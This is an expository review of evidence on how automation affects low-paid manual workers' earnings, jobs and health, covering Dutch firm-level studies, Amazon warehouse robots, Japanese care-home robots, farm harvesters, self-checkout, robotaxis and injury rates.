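Packers and machine operators would mostly fall into the routine group. Maintenance mechanics also work with their hands, but fault-finding is hard to reduce to rules, so they probably belong with the colleagues who gained. The Dutch estimates cannot confirm this, because they group mechanics with engineers, managers and office staff.

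### Income after a large automation project

Robots are only one kind of automation. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) uses a Dutch survey that asks firms what they pay outside specialists for automation services. The data cover 35,567 firms between 2000 and 2016, in shops, transport and offices as well as factories. The study combines spending on physical automation, such as warehouse systems and self-service checkouts, with spending on knowledge-work automation, such as automated customer service.

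Firms tend to automate in bursts. Bessen and colleagues looked for years when a firm's automation spending, as a share of its other costs, was at least three times its usual level. They followed about 100,000 people who had worked for at least three years at a firm that was about to have such a burst, and compared them with workers in the same sector and pay range whose employers had a burst at least five years later.

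Workers at the automating firms lost about 1% of a year's earnings in the year of the burst, and the annual loss grew to 3% four years later. Over the five years, the losses added up to 10% of one year's earnings, or about €4,000. The published version, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025), reports a total loss of 9%.

These averages include everyone who was at the firm beforehand, even those who stayed and lost nothing. An average loss of 10% could mean that everyone lost a tenth of a year's pay, or that one person in ten lost a full year's pay and the rest lost none. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because Bessen and colleagues found no clear change in daily pay among people who had work. Four years after the burst, 12.5% of the remaining workers left the firm within the year, compared with 8.8% in the comparison group.

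Time out of work seems to explain only part of the lost income, although Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the loss to it. By their own figures, workers spent about 13 extra days without a job over the five years, but the loss of 10% of a year's earnings equals about 36 days' pay. A fall in daily pay or hours too small for the study to detect reliably could account for much of the rest.

Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings, even though nearly everyone in the sample qualified for unemployment insurance. Some workers became self-employed, but too few to make up much of the difference.

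The researchers then repeated the analysis for large purchases of computers and found no loss of earnings and no increase in departures. Automation disrupted existing staff more than investment in computers did. But the computer figures cover only hardware, not software, and end in 2016. Danish evidence on chatbots, discussed below, is a better guide to the effects of generative AI.

### Older workers, leavers and the better paid

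Older workers generally lost more. In the 2020 version of the Dutch study of automation spending, workers aged 50 or over lost an average of 3.1% of a year's pay each year, compared with about 1.3% for those in their forties, though the difference is only marginally statistically significant. Older workers were no more likely than others to leave the automating firm, but those who left took longer to find work. Automation also made early retirement about 18% more common, from a low starting point.

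Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen likewise found that robots hurt workers aged 55 and over, and women, more than others. The age difference may arise because, as in Humlum's model, younger production workers have less experience tied to one occupation and more years left to benefit from retraining.

Bessen and colleagues found that workers with less than three years at the firm did not lose income. These workers may have found it easier to adapt, or managers may have hired them with the new equipment in mind.

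In a review of earlier research, Madoń reports that workers who kept jobs at their original plants benefited from automation, while those who had to change employer took large wage cuts. But staying does not protect everyone, since the Dutch routine workers fell behind mainly through pay changes within their firms. Many of the German workers who stayed had also moved to less routine work, which may have protected them more than staying did.

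The evidence is less clear on whether low-paid workers lose more than those in the middle. In the 2020 version of Bessen and colleagues' study, the lowest-paid quarter of workers for their age had the largest estimated losses, but the differences between pay groups could be due to chance. In the published version, older workers and those with a middle level of education lost more. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen found the largest losses from robots among the least educated workers. The studies cover different technologies, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

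Employers save more by replacing better-paid workers, including those who earn more than similar workers elsewhere. Workers who earn such a premium also have more to lose, since their next employer may not pay it. Automation accounted for 52% of the growth in income inequality between 1980 and 2016, according to research co-written by Acemoglu and described in MIT's *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*. About 10 percentage points of that came from firms replacing workers who earned this premium.

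Some low-paid service workers also lost income. Bessen and colleagues' estimates imply that workers lost an average of about 4% of a year's pay each year in retail and wholesale, compared with 1.8% in manufacturing, though the difference could be due to chance. They found no loss in hotels and restaurants, which spent little on automation.

### Do robots make firms grow?

Firms that automate differ from other firms even before they do so. In the year before adoption, the typical Danish adopter had about 58 employees, while a typical firm in the same industry had 11. In the Dutch study of robots, adopters employed about half the usual share of workers with little education. According to *Automation and the Workforce*, young American firms are also among the main adopters, and they may be growing quickly for other reasons.

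In Spain, firms that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their employment by more than 50% over the next 18 years, while firms that never adopted them cut theirs by more than 20%. Comparing the two groups directly could be misleading, because they may have already differed before adoption. To reduce this problem, Koch and colleagues gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled adopters beforehand, and found an employment gain of about 10%. Humlum matched each Danish adopter with a firm of similar size, recent growth and spending on production workers. Neither method can account for unrecorded differences, such as a large new order that leads a firm to buy robots and hire people at the same time.

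Bessen and colleagues found that firms that automated grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than firms that did not. But when they compared the automating firms before and after the burst of spending on automation, employment grew more slowly afterwards and sometimes fell. They also cite a 2020 study by Bonfiglioli and others, who found that robots reduced employment at French firms when they used methods designed to isolate the robots' effect. Adopters may therefore grow faster more because of the kind of firm that buys robots than because of the robots. If so, business stealing explains less of the puzzle, because the adopters were already on course to grow.

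The losses at competitors are harder to explain in this way, and the French estimates probably understate them. The French study included only firms active throughout 2010–2015, so it left out factories that closed because a competitor had robots. Koch and colleagues found that such closures became more common in Spain.

Worker records have a different gap, because they follow people who already have jobs. At Dutch firms that adopted robots, existing workers' hours fell while total hours rose. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to new recruits, whom their worker-level estimates leave out. These studies therefore miss both the newcomers who benefit when an adopter expands and the people whom a shrinking competitor never hires, like the young Germans who started in services instead of factories. People who never get a factory job have no earlier factory wage to compare with their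 later earnings.

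## Cases from low-paid physical work: warehouses, care, farms, shops and driving

The factory studies hardly cover the jobs that most low-paid manual workers do. Warehouses, care homes, farms, shops and taxi services use different machines from car plants, and the evidence on these workplaces is uneven. Economists have studied robots in Japanese nursing homes in some detail, but most public information about warehouse robots comes from one company, Amazon.

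### Warehouses

Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots and more than 1.5 million full-time and part-time employees, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting. The employee figure covers the whole company, including offices, so comparing the two numbers does not show how many people a robot replaces.

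Most of Amazon's warehouse robots carry shelves of goods to workers, who still pick out the items but no longer have to walk to them. Amazon is now adding robotic arms and plans to more than double the number of arms in 2026. An arm called Robin lifts parcels off a conveyor with suction cups, and another, Cardinal, stacks parcels of up to 50 pounds in carts. A third, Vulcan, can sense when it touches an object and handles goods on the highest and lowest shelves, which workers would otherwise have to climb a ladder or bend awkwardly to reach.

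These arms still make mistakes. In research by Amazon's robotics team, the better of two versions of Robin's software gripped a parcel successfully 93.73% of the time. The arm may only need to try again after a failed grip, but warehouses handle so many parcels that even a small error rate leaves a lot of work for people.

New machines also do not always stay in use. In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. By February 2026, Amazon had stopped using it but said it would keep using the underlying technology, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025).

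In October 2025, Karen Weise reported in *The New York Times* on internal Amazon documents about how robots would affect jobs at the company. Amazon's automation team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item. Amazon hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to its American workforce, avoiding more than 600,000 hires. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy.

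Amazon can do all of this without dismissing anyone. If the plan succeeds, most of the losses will fall on people Amazon never hires, as they did on young people in German factory districts.

More recently, however, Amazon has announced plans to hire more than 300,000 people for the 2026 holidays, 20% more than the year before, according to *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires as the rest of retail pulls back* (Bishop, 2026). Seasonal hiring is weak evidence on whether robots replace workers. A robot bought for the December peak would stand idle for much of the year, so warehouses would automate peak work last. Rising sales could also increase holiday hiring even as the labour needed per parcel falls.

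Amazon also raised its minimum starting pay for full-time American operations staff to $20 an hour in September 2026, with average pay close to $24, according to Madan (2026), in *Amazon raises minimum starting pay for full-time core operations employees to $20/hour*. At full-time hours, $24 comes to about $49,900 a year, roughly a third more than the median American stocker or order filler earned in 2025. Amazon may have raised pay because robots made these workers more productive, or simply because it needed to pay more to keep them. Either way, higher wages increase the amount Amazon saves by automating.

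All of these figures come from Amazon's own statements or leaked plans. Outside researchers have mostly examined injuries, which are in dispute, rather than jobs or pay. A study comparing hours worked per parcel at robotic and older warehouses would be much better evidence of displacement than any of the company's totals.

### Care homes

Japan has too few care workers, and its government has given nursing homes subsidies to buy robots. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, used those subsidies to estimate how robots affected staffing at 857 homes in 2017.

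About 26% of the homes had at least one robot. The official definition includes any device that senses something, makes a decision and acts on it, so many of these robots look nothing like a factory arm. Monitoring systems, in 14.9% of homes, alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls. Transfer aids, in 7.7% of homes, help staff move a frail person from a bed to a wheelchair. Some are frames the worker wears and others are separate machines. A few homes had devices to help residents walk or bathe, or robots that talked to them. Staff still did most of the washing, feeding and comforting.

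Nursing homes that buy robots may be better managed or more desperate for staff than others, so comparing them directly could mislead. From 2015, Japan's prefectural governments could use central government funds to subsidise care robots, typically covering half the price, up to about $1,000 per robot in 2017. Some prefectures started sooner and planned to subsidise more robots than others. Eggleston and colleagues used the planned number of subsidised robots per nursing home as an instrument for adoption, and found that it predicted adoption well.

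The method fails if prefectures with generous subsidies differed in other ways that affected staffing. Eggleston and colleagues found no noticeable differences in labour market conditions, and they allowed for other subsidies meant to secure workers or improve facilities. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures had introduced subsidies, which suggests that early and late adopters differed mainly in timing.

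The table gives the difference in staff between homes with and without robots, first by comparing similar homes directly and then by using the instrument.

| Staff | Direct comparison | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | +4% | +28% |
| All nurses | +7% | +39% |
| All employees | +6% | +26% |
| Care workers on regular contracts | +3% | −8% |
| Care workers on non-regular contracts | +8% | about +100% |

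The whole increase came from non-regular staff, who often work part-time and get fewer benefits. The estimated fall in regular care workers is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Because the survey did not record hours, a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would appear to have added staff. Eggleston and colleagues accept that total hours of care may not have changed. The study is therefore stronger evidence that robots did not cause large staff cuts in nursing homes than that they created much extra work.

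The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 more people. That is a lot to attribute to a few sensors or lifting aids in homes that were already nearly full. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that the direct comparison underestimates the effect because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots. This could explain part of the gap between 4% and 28%, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

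A second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022 and found a much smaller difference in staffing. A Cato Institute brief on the results reports that doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more caregivers, or roughly 1.2 people per home. These are correlations, and doubling the number of robots is not the same as buying the first one. But both studies find more staff where there are more robots, with the increase concentrated among non-regular workers.

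#### Pay, turnover and lifting

In 2017, pay was almost identical in nursing homes with and without robots. An earlier version of the subsidy study, from 2021, found that robots lowered the monthly wages of nurses on regular contracts, and suggested that a lighter workload might be the reason. Neither version shows any sign that robots raised anyone's pay. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour (about $10), only about 7% above the average minimum wage of 902 yen. Nursing homes cannot charge more for better care, because the government sets their prices.

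Robots seem to have helped care homes keep their staff. In the instrumental-variable estimate, adopting robots lowered the chance that a manager called retention a problem by about 26 percentage points. Roughly a third of all managers called it one. Turnover also appeared lower, but the difference was not statistically clear. Lee and colleagues likewise found that fewer employees left as homes added robots.

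Less lifting could explain some of the effect on retention. In a Japanese government survey, 14.3% of people who had left care work gave lower back pain as a reason. In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues asked more than 700 managers whether transfer robots reduced workers' physical burden. About 86% said wearable robots did, and 88% said separate machines did. This is encouraging, but the managers had chosen the equipment and did not do most of the lifting, and the study did not measure back pain or the number of lifts. Lighter lifting also can't explain the whole effect, because only 7.7% of homes had transfer aids in 2017, so most of the homes with robots had none.

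In another government survey, 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots felt less psychological burden, and 32% made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Lee and colleagues found that as robots took over a larger share of some tasks, staff put more effort into work that needs a human touch. Residents in homes with more robots had fewer bedsores, and staff restrained them less often. However, homes with more mobility robots had more falls, probably because frail residents tried to move about more.

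Robots also create work, since staff have to maintain them, deal with faults and help residents use them. Eggleston and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Trainum and others that found robots had not yet reduced nursing staff's workload as hoped, mainly in homes that were still trying them out. Japan's results therefore may not apply to homes that buy one or two robots without reorganising the work.

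### Farms

Farms offer a much older example of machines filling a labour shortage. The US government ended the bracero programme for Mexican farm labourers in 1964, partly to raise the wages of American farmworkers. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether wages rose by comparing states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none.

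If farms had kept the same crops and methods, wages should have risen most in the states that lost the most workers. Clemens and colleagues found no measurable effect on wages or on the employment of American workers. Their results were also inconsistent with the wage rise that a simple shortage should have produced, so imprecise data alone don't explain the lack of a measurable effect.

Growers adjusted in other ways. In California, they switched to mechanical harvesters for nearly all canning tomatoes within a few years. Engineers had already developed the harvester, and the loss of cheap labour made it worth buying. Growers of crops that no machine could pick well, such as asparagus, tended to produce less. The policy was meant to help American workers, but they gained little because they were now competing with machines instead of Mexican labourers.

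Whether the harvesters displaced anyone depends on which workers are counted. They replaced few American workers, so domestic employment figures show almost no loss. The braceros had already lost their jobs when the programme ended, but the machines made growers much less likely to need them again.

A more recent case is the "box" milking robot. A cow walks into a stall, and an arm cleans her udder and attaches the cups. Only 6% of American milk came from cows milked this way in 2021, according to *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026), a study for the US Department of Agriculture. Farms with the robots spent less on labour and got more milk from each cow.

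McFadden and Raff estimate that the robots raised farms' net returns by 13%, using a method that accounts for unrecorded differences between farms. The lower spending on labour comes only from comparing farms that had the robots with farms that didn't. Farms that adopted precision technologies, including these robots, had younger, more educated operators and newer barns, so they might have needed less labour anyway.

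Box robots were most common on farms with 50 to 149 cows, where family members do much of the milking without pay. A robot on such a farm may mainly save the farmer from getting up at four in the morning. On a large dairy it is more likely to replace hired milkers, whose work is repetitive and usually needs little formal training. Burney, Escalante and Acharya (2024) point out in *Automatic Milking Systems* that the farm then needs someone to monitor the system, who may need skills the milkers lack and may cost more per hour. The Danish factories similarly spent less on production workers and more on technicians.

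Labour shortages are also part of the reason dairy farms automate. *Labor Constraints and Automation Trends in California and Wisconsin Dairy Farming* reports a 2024 survey of dairy farmers and describes labour shortages, rising wages and trouble keeping workers in both states. Farmers' reasons for buying a machine are evidence of their motives, but not of how many milkers would have had jobs without it.

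### Shops and restaurants

Self-checkout and ordering kiosks automate the information-handling part of a low-paid job. Cashiers identify goods, add up prices and take payment, all of which follow explicit rules. People still do most of the physical work, such as stocking shelves, frying food and wiping tables. Staff also watch the self-checkouts, check ages and sort out errors.

At a self-checkout, customers do much of the cashier's work, scanning and bagging without pay. The shop saves on wages, but the total human effort may hardly fall. Self-checkout is plausibly an example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, which displace workers without raising productivity much.

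Petrol stations went through the same change decades earlier. In *Customer-Employee Substitution* (2017), Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek used American census records from 1977 to 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than comparable full-service ones. The study is one of the few to measure directly how self-service affects jobs. Total employment might fall less in supermarkets, because they can move cashiers into many more kinds of work than petrol stations can offer attendants.

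The Bureau of Labor Statistics has for several years projected that the number of American cashiers will fall by about a tenth over a decade, citing self-service and online shopping among the reasons. Nobody has cleanly separated their effects. The effect of kiosks in fast food restaurants is even harder to judge, because they spread at the same time as delivery apps, which also let customers order without speaking to anyone.

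#### Do minimum wages speed up automation?

In theory, a higher minimum wage can make it worthwhile to replace low-paid workers with machines. Grace Lordan and David Neumark tested this in *People Versus Machines* (2018), using American survey data from 1980 to 2015. They counted how many workers with no more than a high school education held "automatable" jobs, meaning jobs with a high score on Autor and Dorn's index of routine work. They compared these counts across states and years with different minimum wages.

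A $1 wage rise reduced the share of low-skilled workers in automatable jobs by 0.43 percentage points, a modest effect. Those who had been in such jobs became more likely to be out of work or in a worse job, and older workers in manufacturing did particularly badly. The study did not measure the use of machines, so employers may have cut routine jobs without automating them, for example by moving the work abroad or asking the remaining staff to do more.

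Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan, in *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), separated routine cognitive work from routine manual work, which Lordan and Neumark's index combines. After increases in the minimum wage, employment fell in low-paid routine cognitive occupations, such as cashier, relative to other low-paid jobs, but not in routine manual or non-routine occupations. Few people ended up without work because other low-paid jobs grew, but those who had been in routine cognitive jobs lost pay relative to others.

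This is strong evidence that in low-paid services, software threatened counter jobs before robots threatened kitchen jobs. Ordering software was cheap enough that a modest wage rise could lead an employer to adopt it. A robot that packed shopping bags or cleaned tables would have cost much more, if an employer could buy one at all.

The total number of low-paid jobs seems to change little after a minimum wage rise. In *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (2019), Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues examined 138 state-level increases between 1979 and 2016. They found that, over five years, the fall in jobs paying below the new minimum roughly matched the rise in jobs paying at or just above it. They also found some evidence of losses in industries that trade their products across regions, where firms cannot easily pass higher costs on to customers.

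That result is not directly comparable with Acemoglu and Loebbing's minimum-wage simulation, although it makes the simulated job losses look too high. The simulated increase was several times as large as a typical one in the historical data. The simulation also assumes employers have as long as they need to install new machines, whereas the study stops after five years.

In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at big fast food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated in 2025 that fast food employment in the state fell by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country over the following months, or about 18,000 jobs after adjusting for earlier trends. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy, at the University of California, Berkeley, found no loss of jobs. Neither study isolates the effect of kiosks, and higher prices that put off customers could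 explain any job losses just as well as machines could.

### Driving

A driverless taxi completely takes over the central task of a driver's job, whereas most warehouse and care robots do not fully take over the central task of the jobs they affect. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026. It plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). People familiar with the company described these plans to reporters, and the plans depend on vehicle supply, permits and demand.

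The figures for rides are better because California's regulator collects them. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

If a human driver completes two rides an hour, 357,000 rides take about 178,500 hours, which is a 40-hour week for nearly 4,500 people. This rough estimate is probably an upper limit on the work that California's drivers lost in September, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home. At three rides an hour, the estimate falls to about 3,000 people.

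Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. Human drivers also travel empty between fares, but self-employed drivers buy their own fuel and aren't paid for that time, whereas a robotaxi company pays for the empty miles itself. These miles make each robotaxi ride more expensive, which gives drivers some protection for now. Robotaxis also need people to clean, charge and repair them, and to help remotely when a car gets stuck. Many people choose ride-hail driving because they can set their own hours, which few of these jobs allow.

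Drivers' losses from robotaxis would be hard to see in employment statistics. Most ride-hail drivers are self-employed, so they can't be laid off and the American wage survey doesn't cover them. They would wait longer between trips, earn less per hour and perhaps drive less or quit. A convincing estimate would need the platforms' records of trips and earnings, and would compare cities that Waymo had entered with similar cities that it had not.

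In *Drivers of Disruption?* (2018), Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey compared American cities before and after Uber entered. The hourly earnings of conventional taxi drivers fell by around 10%, but the number of drivers did not fall. Robotaxis could have a similar effect at first, because more cars would compete for the same passengers. The later effect may be worse, because robotaxis, unlike Uber, don't create work for new drivers.

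### Why some machines replace workers and others fill vacancies

The five kinds of work differ in ways that help to explain the results.

| Work | Surroundings | Supply of workers | Evidence on jobs and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | Built around the robots | Large, with high seasonal demand | Mostly company statements |
| Japanese care | Homes and bodies that vary | Severe shortage | More staff, mostly non-regular; no sign of higher pay |
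| US farms after 1964 | Fields, with some uniform crops | Sudden shortage | No measurable gain in wages |
| Shops and fast food | Fixed counters and screens | Varies by place and year | Fewer routine cognitive jobs after wage rises |
| Taxis | Public streets | Many self-employed drivers | No good estimate yet |

Comparing the cost of a worker and a machine assumes that the employer can hire someone at the going wage. If nobody applies, the alternative to a robot is an unpicked crop or exhausted night staff, so a machine can be worth buying even if it costs more per hour than a worker would. Labour shortages probably led Japanese care homes to buy robots, with help from subsidies, even though their workers earned little more than the minimum wage.

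Workers do not necessarily gain when machines fill vacancies. A labour shortage normally forces employers to raise pay or improve conditions. In the bracero case, mechanical harvesters relieved the shortage before that happened, and American farmworkers may have missed a pay rise. Japanese carers may have done better, since lighter work is itself an improvement in conditions. But an employer that can keep its staff by providing lifting aids has less reason to raise their wages.

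Workers are easier to replace fully when the workplace can be designed around the machines. Amazon can lay out a warehouse so that robots move shelves across flat floors, and a dairy farmer can build a barn around a robotic milking stall. Care is harder to automate because residents' needs vary. Driving once seemed safe from automation because street conditions vary too, but Waymo now runs driverless cars on open streets in areas it has chosen and mapped. Care could also be automated eventually, despite the variation among residents.

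Employers have more reason to automate well-paid work, but in these cases the price of the machine matters at least as much. A self-checkout or ordering screen can replace a minimum-wage cashier because most of it is software and the customer does the physical part. Taxi drivers also earn modest pay, but their time is one of the largest costs of a ride, so replacing them justifies an expensive driverless car that can work most of the day and night. Nursing homes bought cheap devices that assist workers, and no machine at any price can yet do a care worker's whole job.

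## Bodily strain, injuries and health

In a study of Japanese nursing homes, managers believed that lifting aids eased the physical burden on their staff, but the study did not measure back pain. Research on factories and warehouses uses injury records and health surveys, which are better evidence of how machines affect workers' bodies. Robots seem to have made factory work safer. In Amazon's warehouses, robots were associated with fewer serious injuries but more minor ones.

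### Measuring physical demands

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) uses employers' reports of what each job requires, from about 7,000 workplaces, to sort jobs into five strength levels. A sedentary job involves sitting for at least two-thirds of the day and lifting no more than 10 pounds. A light job can involve lifting up to 25 pounds, and medium, heavy and very heavy jobs require more. According to the Bureau's *Strength levels*, these levels depend on the weight of the load and how much of the day the worker spends lifting or carrying it, so they are a poor guide to how fast someone has to work.

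The bureau advises against comparing these figures with earlier editions, so the survey cannot show whether machines have made American jobs lighter.

Injury records come from employers, who log each case. Regulators turn the logs into a yearly rate:

injury rate = cases ÷ total hours worked × 200,000

The injury rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A warehouse with 24 injuries in a million hours has a rate of 4.8. That was the average for American warehousing in 2024, compared with 2.3 for private industry as a whole, according to official figures in Joye Law Firm's *The Hidden Safety Risks of Warehouse Automation*. One narrower rate counts only injuries that lead to time off, lighter duties or a transfer, and another counts only those that lead to time off.

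*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a review of the kinds of work that roboticists hope to automate, cites estimates that official databases miss up to 70% of workplace injuries. Comparing injury rates at employers with and without robots still works if both groups leave the same proportion unrecorded. But the comparison could mislead if robots change the kinds of injuries workers suffer, because employers may be more likely to record a broken wrist than a sore one.

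Researchers can also measure strain by asking workers about their jobs. A German index developed by Lars Eric Kroll scores occupations for physical and psychological burden. One version uses 39 questions from a survey of 20,000 employees, on matters such as frequent standing and working in smoke or dust, according to *The relationship between physical and psychosocial workplace exposures and life expectancy*. Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, so the index does not capture changes in strain within a job.

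### Strain and pay

The American survey does not report results by pay, but its occupational groups can be compared using the pay of a typical job in each. In the table, "more than light strength" means the medium, heavy and very heavy levels. The strength and training figures are for 2024.

| Occupational group | Jobs needing more than light strength | Jobs a newcomer can prepare for within a month | An occupation in the group and its median pay |
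|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 86% | 16% | Power-line installers, $95,320 |
| Construction and extraction | 73% | 33% | Electricians, $63,190 |
| Transportation and material moving | 70% | 71% | Stockers and order fillers, $37,330 |
| Healthcare support | 47–57% | 52% | Home health and personal care aides, $34,900 |
| Sales | 30% | 59% | Telemarketers, $35,450 |
| Office and administrative support | 6% | 33% | Data entry keyers, $41,340 |
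| All workers | 36% | 36% | $50,980 |

Heavy work is common in both well-paid trades and low-paid jobs, so a machine that took over the lifting would protect some well-paid workers, as well as many low-paid ones, from back strain.

Low-paid work often involves standing rather than heavy lifting. About 85% of waiters' jobs need only light strength, but almost none are sedentary. Across all American jobs, workers spent 55.1% of the workday standing in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. About 53.5% of all workers could pause their work, compared with more than 95% of software developers.

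### Robots and injuries in American factories

For *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues used injury records from about 80,000 American workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. They estimated each commuting zone's exposure to robots much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had, using robot adoption in nine European countries as the instrument. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (1.34 robots per 1,000 workers).

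| Injuries per 100 full-time workers a year | Average | Effect of more robots |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded injuries | 7.13 | −1.17 |
| Injuries leading to time off, lighter duties or a transfer | 4.19 | −0.84 |
| Injuries leading to time off | 2.15 | +0.13 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Robots reduced injuries by about 16%, but not injuries serious enough to require time off work. The time-off records may be less reliable than the others, so an effect could have been missed.

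The reduction came from factories, where injuries fell by 1.75 per 100 workers, or 28%. Gihleb and colleagues found no clear effect in transport, shops or services, which had few industrial robots. They also found that exposed areas had not already been getting safer between 1996 and 2001, before the period they studied.

Exposure rose by only 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers between 2005 and 2011. That implies about 0.3 fewer injuries per 100 workers, which Gihleb and colleagues value at roughly $1.7 billion a year. This estimate is probably too high because it applies the average effect to all US workers, but 58% of the records came from factories, which employ a far smaller share of Americans.

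A plant's injury rate can also fall without any job becoming safer. If robots replace welders, who are often hurt, but not inspectors, who rarely are, the rate falls even though the inspectors' work is unchanged. Gihleb and colleagues point out that the rate accounts for a smaller workforce, but it does not account for a different mix of workers. Their figures suggest that the mix did change. The same increase in robots lowered the share of workers in very physical occupations by 1.5 percentage points, from an average of about 24%.

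Less healthy workers may also be the first to leave. Acemoglu and Restrepo found more claims for disability benefits in areas exposed to robots, and people who have left work with a bad back are no longer at risk of injury there. The remaining workforce would then look healthier even if the robots had improved nobody's health.

### Worse mental health in the same places

In the same American areas, the same increase in robots raised deaths from drug or alcohol abuse by about 10.5%. Residents also reported about half a day more of poor mental health a month, relative to an average of 3.7 days. Gihleb and colleagues found no clear effect on suicides, but they had suicide data from only 542 counties.

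The study gives an average of 391 drug and alcohol deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, which would be nearly half of all American deaths, so either the scale or the label is wrong. The percentage change may still be right, and other research also found increases. Venkataramani and O'Brien found in 2020 that robots increased drug overdose deaths between 1993 and 2007, and a related study linked car plant closures to opioid deaths.

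Injury figures can improve while mental health figures worsen because the two cover different people. If a plant replaces 20 of its 100 workers with robots, its injury records cover the 80 who remain, while the area's health statistics still include the other 20 and the shopkeepers who used to serve them. Those who remain may also worry about being replaced next, even if their work has become lighter.

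### German workers over two decades

Researchers can test this explanation in Germany, because robots did not reduce total employment there. Gihleb and colleagues followed 6,228 German workers between 1994 and 2016 and compared each person's health across years. They based exposure to robots on each worker's industry in 1994, so that later moves away from robots would not distort the results.

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced the chance of having a disability by 0.3 percentage points, or about 5% of the average. It also reduced the chance of having a very physical job by 0.8 points, or about 4%, and, in data that end in 1999, the chance of a work accident by 1.8 points. The last two estimates are only marginally significant.

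In a second test, the researchers estimated exposure from the occupation people had trained for when young, which most had chosen before robots became common. The effects were much larger, with disability falling by 29% and very physical work by 16%, but both were again only marginally significant.

Following individuals largely removes the problem of comparing a healthy workforce with a less healthy one. Some of the problem remains because the data cover workers, so people who stop working through illness can drop out of the data. The German results are still better evidence than the American ones that robots improved the health of particular people.

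Neither test found that robots reduced job or life satisfaction or increased the psychological burden of people's occupations, and job satisfaction rose in the second. This is consistent with the idea that lost jobs, not robots themselves, damaged mental health in the United States. But the German data contain no causes of death, so the two countries' results can't be compared directly. A 2019 study by Abeliansky and Beulmann, using similar German data and a different method, did find that robots worsened mental health.

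### Robotic warehouses

Industrial robots usually operate away from people, whereas pickers in a robotic warehouse have to keep up with the robots that bring them shelves.

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* that warehouse robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. They studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. They used a difference-in-differences design with a third comparison, which can remove more of the fixed differences between buildings than a plain comparison.

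Severe injuries are those that cause someone to miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. The non-severe group includes sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often lead to lighter duties. The total therefore depends on how common each kind was before the robots arrived:

| Injuries per year in an invented warehouse | Severe | Non-severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without robots, case A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
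| With robots, case A | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| Without robots, case B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| With robots, case B | 12 | 53 | 65 |

Total injuries rise if there was originally more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones. Measured by days lost, the robots would appear beneficial whether or not total injuries rose.

The definition also counts the same strained shoulder as severe if the worker goes home and as non-severe if a manager finds them a lighter job. If robotic warehouses have more light jobs to offer, part of the shift from severe to non-severe injuries could come from how managers respond.

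Faster, more repetitive work is a likely cause of many of the non-severe injuries at robotic warehouses. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes an analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites found the work less exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items an hour as people at older sites. Non-severe injuries rose most sharply around Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, and the winter holidays. Burtch and colleagues attribute the increase at least partly to the pace of work.

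An internal Amazon study found that back injuries became more likely as workers picked more items from robotic shelves in a shift, according to US Senate staff (Supply Chain Digest, 2025). Workers told the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) that they had to work faster and for longer at peak times. One said that his delivery station received 120,000 packages when it normally handled 60,000.

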